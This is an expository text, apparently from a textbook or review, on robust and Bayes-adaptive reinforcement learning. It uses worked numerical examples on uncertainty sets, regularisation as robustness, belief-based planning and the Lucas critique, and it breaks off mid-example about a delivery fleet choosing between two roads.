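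Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, tested a robust planner with a deliberately faulty model. Their method, DR-FREE, minimises a quantity called free energy. It is the sum of the expected cost and the divergence between the agent's actual behaviour and a reference, which can describe the goal. DR-FREE minimises the highest free energy over a Kullback-Leibler set around the trained model. The resulting policy chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to

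q(a | s) × exp( −c(a) − η(s, a) − w(s, a) ),

where q is the reference probability of the action, c is its direct cost, η is the radius and w is the rest of the worst-case cost. A larger radius thus makes an action less likely.

In the first experiments, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal in a three-by-two-metre arena without hitting obstacles. Its model came from data in which every new position was off by a tenth of the previous position's coordinates. DR-FREE reached the goal in every run, while the same kind of planner without robustness hit an obstacle unless the direct path was clear. When the model was accurate, DR-FREE also succeeded with a radius of zero, which suggests the model's error caused the failures.

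The comparison with MaxDiff, an earlier method, is less convincing. Shafiei and colleagues ran MaxDiff with a planning horizon of two steps, its worst setting. With better settings, MaxDiff reached the goal every time using the same faulty model.

Another experiment used a simulated four-legged robot whose model was trained on 10,000 random transitions. Over 30 runs, DR-FREE had the highest average return and never ended an episode early in a failed posture. Its non-robust version, with a radius of zero, failed in 6% of episodes, MaxDiff in 20% and a third planner in 23%. If each run was one episode, 6% is only about two failures, so the gap between DR-FREE and its non-robust version could be due to chance.

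The choice of radius is the weakest part of the method. For the wheeled robot, Shafiei and colleagues made the radius grow with distance from the goal, reasoning that the agent should be more confident near its destination. This choice has little to do with where the model was wrong, and it further biases the robot toward the goal. When they increased the radius by 50%, the term η outweighed the obstacle cost, and the robot drove into an obstacle. DR-FREE has no procedure for estimating the radius from data.

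### A robust market maker

A market maker continuously offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, but loses money if it holds many shares when the price falls. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making Under Evolving Uncertainty*, trained a policy that sets both prices and the quantities on offer. Its uncertainty set surrounds the predictions of a network ensemble and uses a smoothed Wasserstein distance. One parameter sets the size of the set, and another sets the amount of smoothing, which affects how the worst case spreads probability over outcomes. In their tests, changing the smoothing affected the policy's offers much more than changing the size did.

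They first trained policies in a calm simulated market and tested them there and in five disturbed versions. They chose the robust settings by the Sharpe ratio, the average profit divided by its standard deviation, in separate validation runs. Robustness made profits steadier, usually with a small drop in the average. In the calm market, it lowered average profit by 2.1% and the standard deviation by 20.5%. When sell orders greatly outnumbered buy orders, the reductions were 0.5% and 45.3%. When offers were less likely to find a taker, robustness lowered average profit by 10.4%.

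The results on historical data from four US shares were less consistent. The table shows the Sharpe ratio and average profit for 2020, which included the start of the COVID-19 crisis. Chen and colleagues selected the settings for one robust policy by profit in the validation data and for the other by Sharpe ratio.

| Share | Trading activity | No robustness | Robust, chosen by profit | Robust, chosen by Sharpe ratio |
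|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | high | 1.87 / 419 | 4.55 / 468 | 5.52 / 207 |
| Tesla | high | 1.57 / 1,394 | 2.41 / 1,547 | 3.95 / 1,067 |
| McCormick | low | −0.73 / −669 | −0.74 / −610 | −0.79 / −721 |
| Twilio | low | −0.08 / −74 | 0.43 / 92 | −0.27 / −152 |

For the two heavily traded shares, the policies chosen by profit improved both profit and Sharpe ratio. The policies chosen by Sharpe ratio were steadier but earned less than the non-robust policy on all four shares. For Tesla in 2019, choosing by Sharpe ratio raised the ratio from 1.56 to 4.74 but cut profit by 79%. Robustness helped little with McCormick, where the policies had few opportunities to trade and lost money in both years.

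Chen and colleagues conclude that robustness is more valuable in times of stress, but the evidence is mixed. Between 2019 and 2020, the best relative improvement in the Sharpe ratio rose from 162% to 195% for Apple but fell from 204% to 152% for Tesla.

In the simulated market, the agent's quotes do not affect share prices or incoming orders. A fixed formula makes a trade less likely as the gap between the buying and selling price widens. The tests on historical data use the same formula with recorded prices. The agent pays for its own effect on the price only when it sells off the shares left at the end of the day. In a real market, other traders could learn how the policy sets its prices and exploit it, or competitors could undercut it. Chen and colleagues leave such reactions to future work. Preparing for them would require a set of rules for how the market responds to a policy, which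 a later section discusses.

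## When regularising a policy is the same as making it robust

Many reinforcement learning programs include a regularising term that rewards a policy for being random or for staying close to a reference policy, usually to encourage exploration or keep training stable. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that such a term can also replace an uncertainty set, so the planner gets a worst-case policy without searching for the worst model at every step. But each regularising term corresponds to a particular uncertainty set and protects only against the errors in that set.

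### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the exact rewards. In a given state, let r be the list of estimated rewards for each action, and let p be the list of probabilities with which the policy takes each action. The expected reward is r · p, the sum of each reward times its probability. The true rewards may differ from r by any list of errors whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squares) is at most a.

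An error list e changes the expected reward by e · p. For a given length, this product is lowest when e points in the opposite direction to p, where it equals −a‖p‖, with ‖p‖ standing for the length of p. The worst-case expected reward is therefore

r · p − a‖p‖.

The length of p is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and 1/√n if it takes n actions equally often, so the penalty is smaller when the policy randomises. The table shows an example with estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and a = 0.5.

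| Policy | Estimated reward | Length of p | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Each action half the time | 0.950 | 0.707 | 0.596 |
| First action 4/7 of the time | 0.957 | 0.714 | 0.600 |

The last policy is the best one. The errors that hurt it most lower the two rewards by 0.4 and 0.3, to 0.6 each, so the agent can't gain by changing the mixture. If the estimates are correct, this protection lowers the expected reward by 0.043.

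Randomising helps here because the two errors share one budget, which makes the uncertainty set s-rectangular. If each reward could be wrong by 0.5 regardless of the other, as in an (s, a)-rectangular set, the worst-case rewards would be 0.5 and 0.4, and the agent should always take the first action. According to Kumar and colleagues, the best policy for a shared budget ignores every action whose estimated value is below a threshold and takes the others with probabilities proportional to their excess over it. In the example the threshold is 0.6, and the excesses of 0.4 and 0.3 give probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7. If the second action's estimated reward were below 0.5, the policy would never take it.

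In a sequence of decisions, the planner subtracts a‖p‖ from the expected reward in every state and otherwise plans as usual. Derman and colleagues prove that this gives exactly the worst-case value of every policy. An extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), adds that a program can improve the policy using transitions from the nominal model alone.

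### Uncertain transitions

The same argument works for errors in the transition probabilities, except that their effect depends on the values of the next states. Let V be the list of these values, and let b limit the Euclidean length of the errors in all of a state's transition probabilities together. An error in the probability of moving to s′ after action *a* changes the policy's value by γ · p(a) · V(s′) times the error. The numbers p(a)V(s′), taken as one list, have the length ‖p‖ · ‖V‖, so the total penalty for reward and transition errors is

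‖p‖ · (a + γb‖V‖).

Derman and colleagues call the resulting decision process twice regularised because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The planner has to recalculate the penalty whenever its estimate of that function changes.

Kumar and colleagues found that this set includes impossible errors. Transition probabilities must sum to 1, so the errors for each action must sum to 0, but some errors in the set don't. The correction replaces ‖V‖ with the spread of the values, which is the length of V after subtracting the average value from every entry.

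At the shuttle's crossing, the model's errors are −0.1 for the probability that the pedestrian waits and +0.1 for the probability that she steps out, so the error vector has length 0.141. The next states are worth 1 and 0, so V has length 1 and spread 0.707. Ignoring discounting, the corrected penalty for keeping speed is 0.141 × 0.707 = 0.1, which lowers the estimate from 0.9 to the true value of 0.8. The original penalty lowers it to 0.759, because it allows the probability of waiting to fall by 0.141 without changing the probability of stepping out. In 2023 Derman and colleagues acknowledged that the correction makes policies less cautious, though it takes some extra computation.

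Their convergence proof for the original penalty also requires a small uncertainty set. With Euclidean distance, b must be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. For γ = 0.99 and 100 states, this limit is about 0.001, which lets only about 0.0007 of probability shift from one next state to another.

Another common uncertainty set lets the adversary replace a fixed share e of every transition distribution with any distribution. The adversary always chooses to move to the state with the lowest value. This shrinks the transition matrix towards a matrix with identical rows, so by the earlier result on such matrices, the robust policy is the best policy for the discount factor (1 − e)γ.

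### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler penalties

The most common regularising term is the entropy of the policy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a). It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum of ln n if the policy takes all n available actions equally often. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward plus α times the entropy, where α is the temperature. In a single decision, the best policy under this objective takes each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α), where r(a) is the reward for action a.

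A Kullback-Leibler penalty instead subtracts α times the divergence of p from a reference policy q. If q is uniform, the divergence equals ln n − H(p), so the two methods lead to the same policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that maximising entropy protects against a set of reward errors. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended this to Kullback-Leibler penalties and a wider family of divergences. In one state, the Kullback-Leibler penalty corresponds to all lists of true rewards r̃ for which

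Σ q(a) exp( (r(a) − r̃(a)) / α ) ≤ 1.

The worst list in this set is r̃(a) = r(a) − α ln( p(a)/q(a) ), where p is the policy and q is the reference. It lowers the reward of every action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a uniform reference and α = 0.5, the best policy takes the first action 55% of the time. Under the worst list for that policy, both actions have a reward of about 0.95, whereas an agent that always took the first action would have a worst-case reward of 0.65.

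This set contains no list in which every reward is lower than estimated, so it doesn't cover a state that is worse than expected whatever the agent does. The set also makes the agent sometimes take bad actions. If the second reward were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the policy would still choose that action 14% of the time, whereas the Euclidean penalty with a = 0.5 would rule it out.

Derman and colleagues describe the set for the entropy term differently, with a separate interval of possible errors for each action. For α = 1, the interval runs from ln(1/p(a)) upwards. The interval has to depend on p(a) because fixed, separate intervals can't reproduce entropy, which depends on all the action probabilities together. The set of possible errors therefore changes with the policy. The shared budget in the formula above avoids this within one state, but Eysenbach and Levine average the budget over the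 states that the policy visits, which makes the set depend on the policy again.

One can also start from a set of possible rewards and look for a single reward function for which maximum-entropy learning produces a policy robust to that set. According to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), such a function always exists, but it is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the uncertainty sets for a broad class of regularising terms and shows that the equivalence between regularisation and robustness holds for every policy, not only the best one.

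### An adversary that pays for its changes

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version of worst-case planning without a fixed set. The adversary may choose any next-state distribution P, but pays θ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate P̂. It therefore minimises

Σ P(s′)V(s′) + θ · KL(P, P̂).

To find the minimum, define a distribution P\* by multiplying each estimated probability P̂(s′) by exp(−V(s′)/θ) and dividing by the total Z = Σ P̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/θ). Solving this definition for V(s′) and substituting the result turns the expression into

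−θ ln Z + θ · KL(P, P\*).

A divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary chooses P\* and the minimum is

−θ ln Σ P̂(s′) exp( −V(s′)/θ ).

This is an average of the next states' values that gives extra weight to low ones. The planner uses it instead of the ordinary average and doesn't have to search for the worst model. Economists call this the multiplier form because θ is the multiplier that would enforce a limit on the divergence.

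At the crossing, with an estimated probability of 0.1 that the pedestrian steps out, θ = 1 gives Z = 0.9 × e⁻¹ + 0.1 = 0.431. Keeping speed is then worth −ln 0.431 = 0.84, slightly less than the 0.85 for slowing down. The adversary raises the probability of stepping out to 0.23, which lowers the expected value to 0.77, and the penalty for changing the probability adds back 0.07. With θ = 2, keeping speed is worth 0.87, so the shuttle does not slow down.

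An agent that trusted its model completely but disliked risk could use the same formula. When θ is large, the formula gives approximately the average value minus the variance divided by 2θ. The variance at the crossing is 0.09 however many recordings there are, so the multiplier form, like MOPO's penalty, penalises chance as if it were lack of knowledge unless the designer raises θ as data accumulate.

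### What entropy does for changed transitions

Entropy regularisation is exactly equivalent to robustness against errors in the reward. For errors in the transitions, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the policy must be trained on a different reward. This reward is 1/T times the logarithm of the original reward, where T is the number of steps in an episode, plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count more heavily, and the entropy term favours situations where the outcome is already random, which an adversary can exploit less. Calculating this reward requires a good model of the environment, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

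The bound covers a set of transition models at least as large as the policy's entropy over the episode, so a higher temperature tends to give more protection. In one test, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole that an optimiser moved to the worst position. Policies with and without the entropy term almost always succeeded when the shift was small. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy did, and with larger shifts neither succeeded. In tests that changed the masses of simulated robots, maximum-entropy learning did about as well as two purpose-built robust methods if the temperature was high.

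Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this gap between rewards and transitions is unavoidable. No non-zero penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transition model can equal the worst-case loss over a set of transition models for every reward function. This is because when all rewards are zero, every transition model gives a return of zero, so the penalty would have to be zero too. The result does not apply to the twice regularised penalty, which contains V and therefore depends on the rewards.

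Ashlag and colleagues also study a different term, the entropy of the states that the policy visits. A policy with random actions may still stay close to one route, so a large obstacle can stop it. Rewarding state entropy encourages the policy to use several routes. The strength of the term determines which reward errors it protects against. Suppose there are 100 states and the error budget is 0.1. A very weak term protects against an adversary that can lower each state's reward by at most 0.1. A very strong one protects against an adversary that only has to keep the average reduction within 0.1, so it can lower a single state's reward by 10.

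Ashlag and colleagues found in experiments that state entropy helped when they placed obstacles in the policy's way, and did no harm under small, uniform disturbances. The benefit shrank when the program had few trial runs for estimating which states the policy visited. They also prove that entropy terms can make the worst outcomes arbitrarily worse for an agent designed to guard against bad luck as well as model error.

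Another 2025 paper, *Viability of Future Actions*, combines action entropy with safety constraints. Fewer actions keep the agent safe near a constraint, so less entropy is available there and the policy's most likely path stays further from the constraint. Experiments confirmed that this path is robust to noise in the actions. This robustness matters if engineers switch off the policy's randomness after training. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, always taking the more likely action would reduce the worst-case reward from 0.60 to 0.50.

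### Speed

Derman and colleagues compared their penalty with a general-purpose optimiser that searched for the worst model in each state. On a 5 × 5 grid, the two methods assigned the same value to a fixed policy, but the penalty took 0.02 seconds and the optimiser 54.8. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty, nearly two minutes with the optimiser, and 0.01 seconds with ordinary planning. Much of the gap between the two robust methods is due to the optimiser being slow. Kumar and colleagues later solved problems with 100 states and 20 actions, taking 1.1 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary planning for the most common distances, while linear programming took more than 16,000 times as long.

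In 2023 Derman and colleagues also trained neural networks on three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A training step took about 0.8 milliseconds with the penalty, 7.6 with an explicit worst-case search and 0.2 with neither. When they then changed physical properties such as gravity, the regularised policies mostly did about as well as the explicitly robust ones, and both usually did better than ordinary policies. Changing the mass of the pole, however, affected all three similarly. The theory doesn't explain these gains. The uncertainty set had a radius of 0.0001, so no transition probability could change by more than that, whereas a change in gravity can lead to a completely different next state.

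### Uncertainty about physical properties

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so no planner can list the values of all possible next states to calculate the length of V. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) instead puts the uncertainty set around the parameters of the transition model, which could be physical properties such as friction. The penalty then depends on how strongly a small change in the parameters would affect the value of the next state. For programs without a world model, Zhang and colleagues use the observed next state as the centre of a normal distribution and treat that centre as the uncertain parameter.

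The experiments used two kinds of error set. Those with a fixed shape limit either the sum of the absolute errors or their Euclidean length. The other kind adapts its shape, allowing larger errors in parameters to which the value is more sensitive. All policies were trained in a single unmodified simulator. The table shows some of the average returns when one property varied over a range during testing.

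| Robot and changed property | No penalty | Fixed set, sum | Fixed set, Euclidean | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole, pole length | 393 | 445 | 424 | 431 |
| Two-legged walker, joint damping | 607 | 390 | 528 | 515 |
| Four-legged robot, body density | 471 | 442 | 473 | 602 |
| Four-legged robot, ground friction | 684 | 777 | 768 | 970 |

A fixed set helped with some changes and did harm with others. The adaptive set had the best average rank among six methods on each of the three tasks that Zhang and colleagues report in detail. On the walker, however, it was barely ahead of using no penalty, and results varied widely between runs. They also tested ordinary regularisation of the network's weights, which has no connection to errors in the environment. It often made policies less robust on the simpler robots, although on the four-legged one it sometimes came close to the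 adaptive set.

Zhang and colleagues then transferred policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot and ran 50 trials of each. The policy with the adaptive set could stand, but the unregularised one could not. In the walking task, the unregularised policy hardly moved the robot's legs. The regularised policy moved them and was faster, but still did much worse than in the simulator.

### Errors outside the set

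A penalty's guarantee can hold even when the resulting policy is poor. At the crossing, the estimated values are 0.9 for keeping speed and 0.85 for slowing down. The second estimate is correct, but the true value of keeping speed is 0.8. Suppose the operators treat these values like uncertain rewards and choose a Euclidean budget of 0.1, just large enough to cover this error. The robust policy keeps speed 69% of the time, with a guaranteed value of 0.809. Its true value is 0.816, so the guarantee holds, but always slowing down would be worth 0.85. With an entropy term (α = 0.1) instead, the shuttle keeps its speed 62% of the time, for a true value of 0.819.

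Both methods treat the two estimates as equally doubtful, so they hedge between the actions when they should avoid one of them. An uncertainty set that allows an error of 0.1 only for keeping speed would make the shuttle slow down every time. Kumar and colleagues' (s, a)-rectangular penalty allows such a set, because each state-action pair has its own radius. But to choose these radii, the operators, like MOPO's users, need to know where the model is likely to be wrong.

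## Keeping a belief over models and adapting during use

An agent can also learn about the environment while it acts and use what it learns in later decisions. To do this, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the models that might be true. After each observation, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Unlike worst-case planning, this approach needs a probability for each model.

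### The belief as part of the state

In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the state consists of the ordinary state s and the belief b. The planning equation becomes

V(s, b) = max over *a* of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′, b′) ],

where P(s′ | s, a, b) is the average of the models' transition probabilities, weighted by the belief, and b′ is the updated belief after the agent sees s′. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes this as a special kind of partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a process in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the true model.

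Suppose the shuttle has to pass two crossings on an icy morning. The operators assign probability 0.4 to good tyre grip and 0.6 to bad grip. Braking late works with probability 0.95 if the grip is good and 0.50 if it is bad. Braking late is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. Stopping gently is worth 0.70 whether the grip is good or bad, and the operators learn nothing about the grip from it.

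At a single crossing, braking late is worth 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68 and stopping is worth 0.70, so the shuttle should stop. With two crossings, braking late at the first one also tests the grip. If it works, the probability of good grip rises to 0.38/0.68, or 0.56, and braking late again is worth 0.75. If it fails, the probability falls to 0.06 and the shuttle should stop at the second crossing. The second crossing is therefore worth 0.735 on average after a test, compared with 0.70 without one. This difference of 0.035 is the value of information. It exceeds the 0.02 lost by braking late at the first crossing, so the shuttle should brake late there.

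The test is worthwhile only because its result changes what the shuttle does next. On a longer route, the shuttle can use the result more often. With the grip known, the shuttle would earn an average of 0.80 per crossing. A worst-case planner that allows for bad grip stops at every crossing and never learns whether stopping was necessary.

### How limited training data hide part of the environment

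In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued that an agent may need to adapt in this way even when it can see the whole state. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a map, or it can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. The map shows exactly where the otters are, and the robot can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly. But if it can read only 90% of new maps, looking through the windows is better. The otters' location is in effect hidden, because the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read a new one.

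Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. Each episode begins by drawing a model from a belief over models based on the training data, and the agent acts in that model without knowing which one it is. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classifies this as a Bayes-adaptive process and applies it to offline learning. If the true environment comes from the assumed prior, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in use.

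An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, but in an epistemic POMDP every such policy may do badly. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which an agent guesses what a picture shows until it guesses correctly, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. Suppose the agent believes that a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. The table compares three policies.

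| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | unlimited, since one picture in five is never solved |
| Guess "shirt" 2/3 of the time and "coat" 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.2 |

The last policy uses memory and is the best overall. The middle one is the best policy without memory, and its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard program on this kind of task, it learned to repeat its first guess. On the training pictures, it did as well as policies that changed their guess, but it did worse on new pictures.

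The amount of randomness has to match the agent's uncertainty. An entropy term encourages randomness everywhere, even in situations the agent knows well, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They also prove that the best policy may take actions that would not be best in any of the possible environments. Looking through the windows is one such action, because every zoo has a map that an agent better at reading maps could follow instead.

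LEEP, a method tested in 2021, trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each one for differing from a combined policy. On four video games from the Procgen collection, with 200 training levels per game, it achieved higher returns on new levels than a standard method with an entropy term in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard method's return on new levels fell during training until it was worse than acting at random, while LEEP's did not. LEEP relies on randomness and has no memory of earlier steps, and its four policies are a crude substitute for a full belief over models.

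### Beliefs learned from fixed data

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares belief-based learning with pessimism in a game with two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the data contain only plays of this machine. The predictions of an ensemble of networks differ about ten times as much for the other machine, so an agent with a large uncertainty penalty never tries it. An agent that plans with the ensemble as its belief tries the unknown machine for a while and then commits to the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. For example, the known machine is expected to pay out 50 times in 100 plays. Spending ten of those plays on a machine that never pays out would lose 5 payouts, whereas switching to a machine that pays out 90% of the time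 could gain as many as 40.

NEUBAY, the method for larger problems, trains a policy with memory on simulated runs that are often 64 to 512 steps long. Most model-based methods use much shorter runs because errors accumulate. But a short run ends with an estimate of all later rewards, and without a penalty this estimate tends to be far too high. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and only 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY ends a run when the networks disagree too much, but still counts the estimated later rewards, so training does not specifically push the policy to avoid uncertainty. On 33 data sets, NEUBAY did about as well overall as the leading pessimistic methods, and it had the best published result on seven. It helped most when the recorded behaviour was poor.

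Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, combine a belief with pessimism. Their method, PhyB, works as follows:

1. Train a large pool of world models and draw ten of them at random.
2. For each state and action, let every model predict the value q of what follows, and keep the five models with the lowest predictions.
3. Average these predictions with weights proportional to exp(−q/λ), so that lower values count more.

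The weights have the same form as those of Hansen and Sargent's adversary, but apply to whole models instead of next states. PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 D4RL data sets, compared with 88.2 for the best other method and 68.0 for RAMBO. On three data sets, Lin and colleagues varied how many models they drew and how many they kept. Scores were highest when they drew only five and kept them all, the least pessimistic setting they tried.

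Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's value estimate as a strict lower bound on the true return if the true model is among those drawn. However, their theorem allows an average overestimate of λγ ln k/(1 − γ), where k is the number of models kept. With their settings and γ = 0.99, this is about 53 units of reward. In the training runs they plotted, the estimate stayed below the true return. PhyB's policy depends only on the current state, so it can't learn from what happens during use.

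### One policy for many partially observed environments

An agent without a reliable belief can still adapt if its policy has memory and training prepares it for every model in a set. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of environments in which the agent sees only part of the state and doesn't know which environment it is in. The paper's policies are finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node.

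The algorithm finds the environment in which the current policy does worst, adjusts the policy to do better there, and repeats. To find the worst case among more than 100,000 environments, it uses their shared structure instead of checking each one. The worst-case environment stays fixed while the policy runs, whereas in a rectangular set the adversary can choose again in every state. The policy can therefore benefit from inferring which environment it is in.

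In one example, a robot must cross a grid with a rock in one of three places. It can detect only whether the rock is in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy optimised for one position of the rock hits the rock at least once on average in one of the other environments. A robust policy with two memory nodes has at most a 2% chance of hitting it in each of the three.

No algorithm can find the best policy for every problem of this kind, so the method searches for a good one instead. It can get stuck in a local optimum, and improving the policy in one environment can make it worse in another. The tests used simulations with discrete states, and Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) notes that real-world use will require handling continuous states.

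### What robust behaviour implies about an agent's model

All these methods use models to train a policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under certain conditions an agent must learn a causal model to be robust. A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities. The theorem concerns an agent whose regret stays low after a wide range of interventions, which are outside changes to the environment's variables. Someone who sees only the agent's decisions after these changes can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model.

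The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.2 and ignores the shuttle. The shuttle learns that, with probability q, a warden will hold her back. Keeping speed is then worth 1 − 0.2(1 − q), and slowing down is worth 0.85. An optimal shuttle keeps its speed once q exceeds 0.25. An observer who knows what the outcomes are worth and sees the switch at 0.25 can calculate that the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. By combining interventions on different variables, the proof recovers the probabilities for everything that influences the reward.

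The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, that its decision doesn't affect the environment, and that its regret is low for interventions on every variable. It also requires the best decision to depend on the state of the environment, and it excludes rare, finely tuned cases. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary Markov decision processes, because actions in them change the state, but Richens and Everitt expect that an extension is possible. If regret is small but not zero, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links can go undetected.

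"Robust" also has a narrower meaning here than in worst-case planning. A shuttle that always stops earns 0.70 whether the grip is good or bad, and it needs no model of the grip. But its regret is 0.25 when the grip is good, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A cautious policy like this may be enough to guarantee a modest result, but an agent needs the model if it is to do nearly as well as possible after every change.

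*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals over several steps, and shows that an optimal agent that plans only one step ahead need not learn the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only low average regret and allows random policies. In his main test, the agent bets on whether n attempts at an action will lead to a given next state more than k times, and then must make the attempts. If the true probability is 0.2 and n is 100, an optimal agent bets on "more" for every k from 0 to 19. Subtracting one half from the number of these bets, 20, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.195. The remaining error shrinks as n grows and as the agent's regret falls.

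Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of the state needs memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, and in each case one bet is clearly more likely to win. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must often bet wrongly after at least one of them. These results cover only what the tests measure, so an agent that nobody tests on ice may have learned nothing about ice. They also show only that an observer can extract certain information from the agent's behaviour, not that its program contains and uses a separate model.

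### Computation, priors and irreversible tests

Ghosh and colleagues note that finding the exact best policy under a belief is intractable in all but the simplest problems. In the icy example, the belief is a single number. With ten states, two actions and unknown transitions, it depends on 200 separate counts, and the planner has to account for how each possible observation would change them. Practical methods replace the belief with a few networks, which may all share the same mistake. Even this takes a lot of computation, and PhyB's training time grows in proportion to the number of models it draws.

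An agent with a poor prior may never correct it. In the icy example, braking late at the first crossing is worthwhile only if the initial probability of good grip is above about 0.38. With a prior of 0.35, the shuttle stops at both crossings. Stopping reveals nothing about the grip, so its belief stays at 0.35. If the operators start every morning with this prior, the shuttle will never discover that the grip is usually good. More observations also can't help if the true environment is not among the models, a problem covered in a later section.

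The example also assumed that the shuttle can continue after a failed attempt. If a failure ended the journey, braking late at the first crossing would be worth 1.19 in total, compared with 1.40 for stopping at both. A Bayes-adaptive planner accounts for this only if its models include the consequence, which the agent can't safely discover by trying. Some of the results above rule out such irrecoverable failures by assumption. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the agent can reach a goal from every state, and Nayebi's theorem on transition probabilities assumes that it can get from any state to any other.

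Rigter responds by making the belief-based planner risk-averse. It maximises the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, whether they result from bad luck or an unfavourable model. This discourages tests that might end badly. However, the planner computes the worst outcomes from the same belief, so a disaster that the prior rules out does not affect the plan.

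## Retraining a policy in an environment that adapts to it

The methods covered so far guard against errors in estimating an environment that stays the same whichever policy the agent chooses. If the environment adapts to the policy, an estimate can be exactly right when the agent makes it and wrong once the new policy is in use. Robert Lucas raised this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) about the statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. The models described how consumers and firms had behaved in the past, but that behaviour depended on their expectations, which a new policy would change. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, applies even to a model that describes the economy perfectly up to the day the policy changes.

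### Lucas's examples

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Earlier economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expect every tax change to be permanent. But a government fighting a recession offers a temporary credit, and firms then invest sooner to claim it before it ends. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the assumption of permanence implies. He noted that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

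Another example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, suppliers see the price of their own product rise but can't immediately tell whether all other prices are rising too. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output is 1% above its trend. Data from a period when average inflation stays at 2% will show a steady relation between inflation and output. But if the government permanently raises average inflation to 4%, people come to expect 4% and the extra output disappears.

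The models nevertheless produced good short-term forecasts. Lucas attributed this to forecasters re-estimating them from recent data, which let the models follow slow changes in behaviour. Their success did not show that they could predict the effects of untried economic policies. Operators of learned policies often respond to a shift in the environment in the same way, by collecting new data and training the policy again.

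### A fleet with two roads

Suppose a delivery fleet sends a share x of its vehicles by a back road and the rest by a motorway. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes 20 + 20x minutes, because the vehicles slow each other down. The average time is

x(20 + 20x) + 30(1 − x) = 30 − 10x + 20x².

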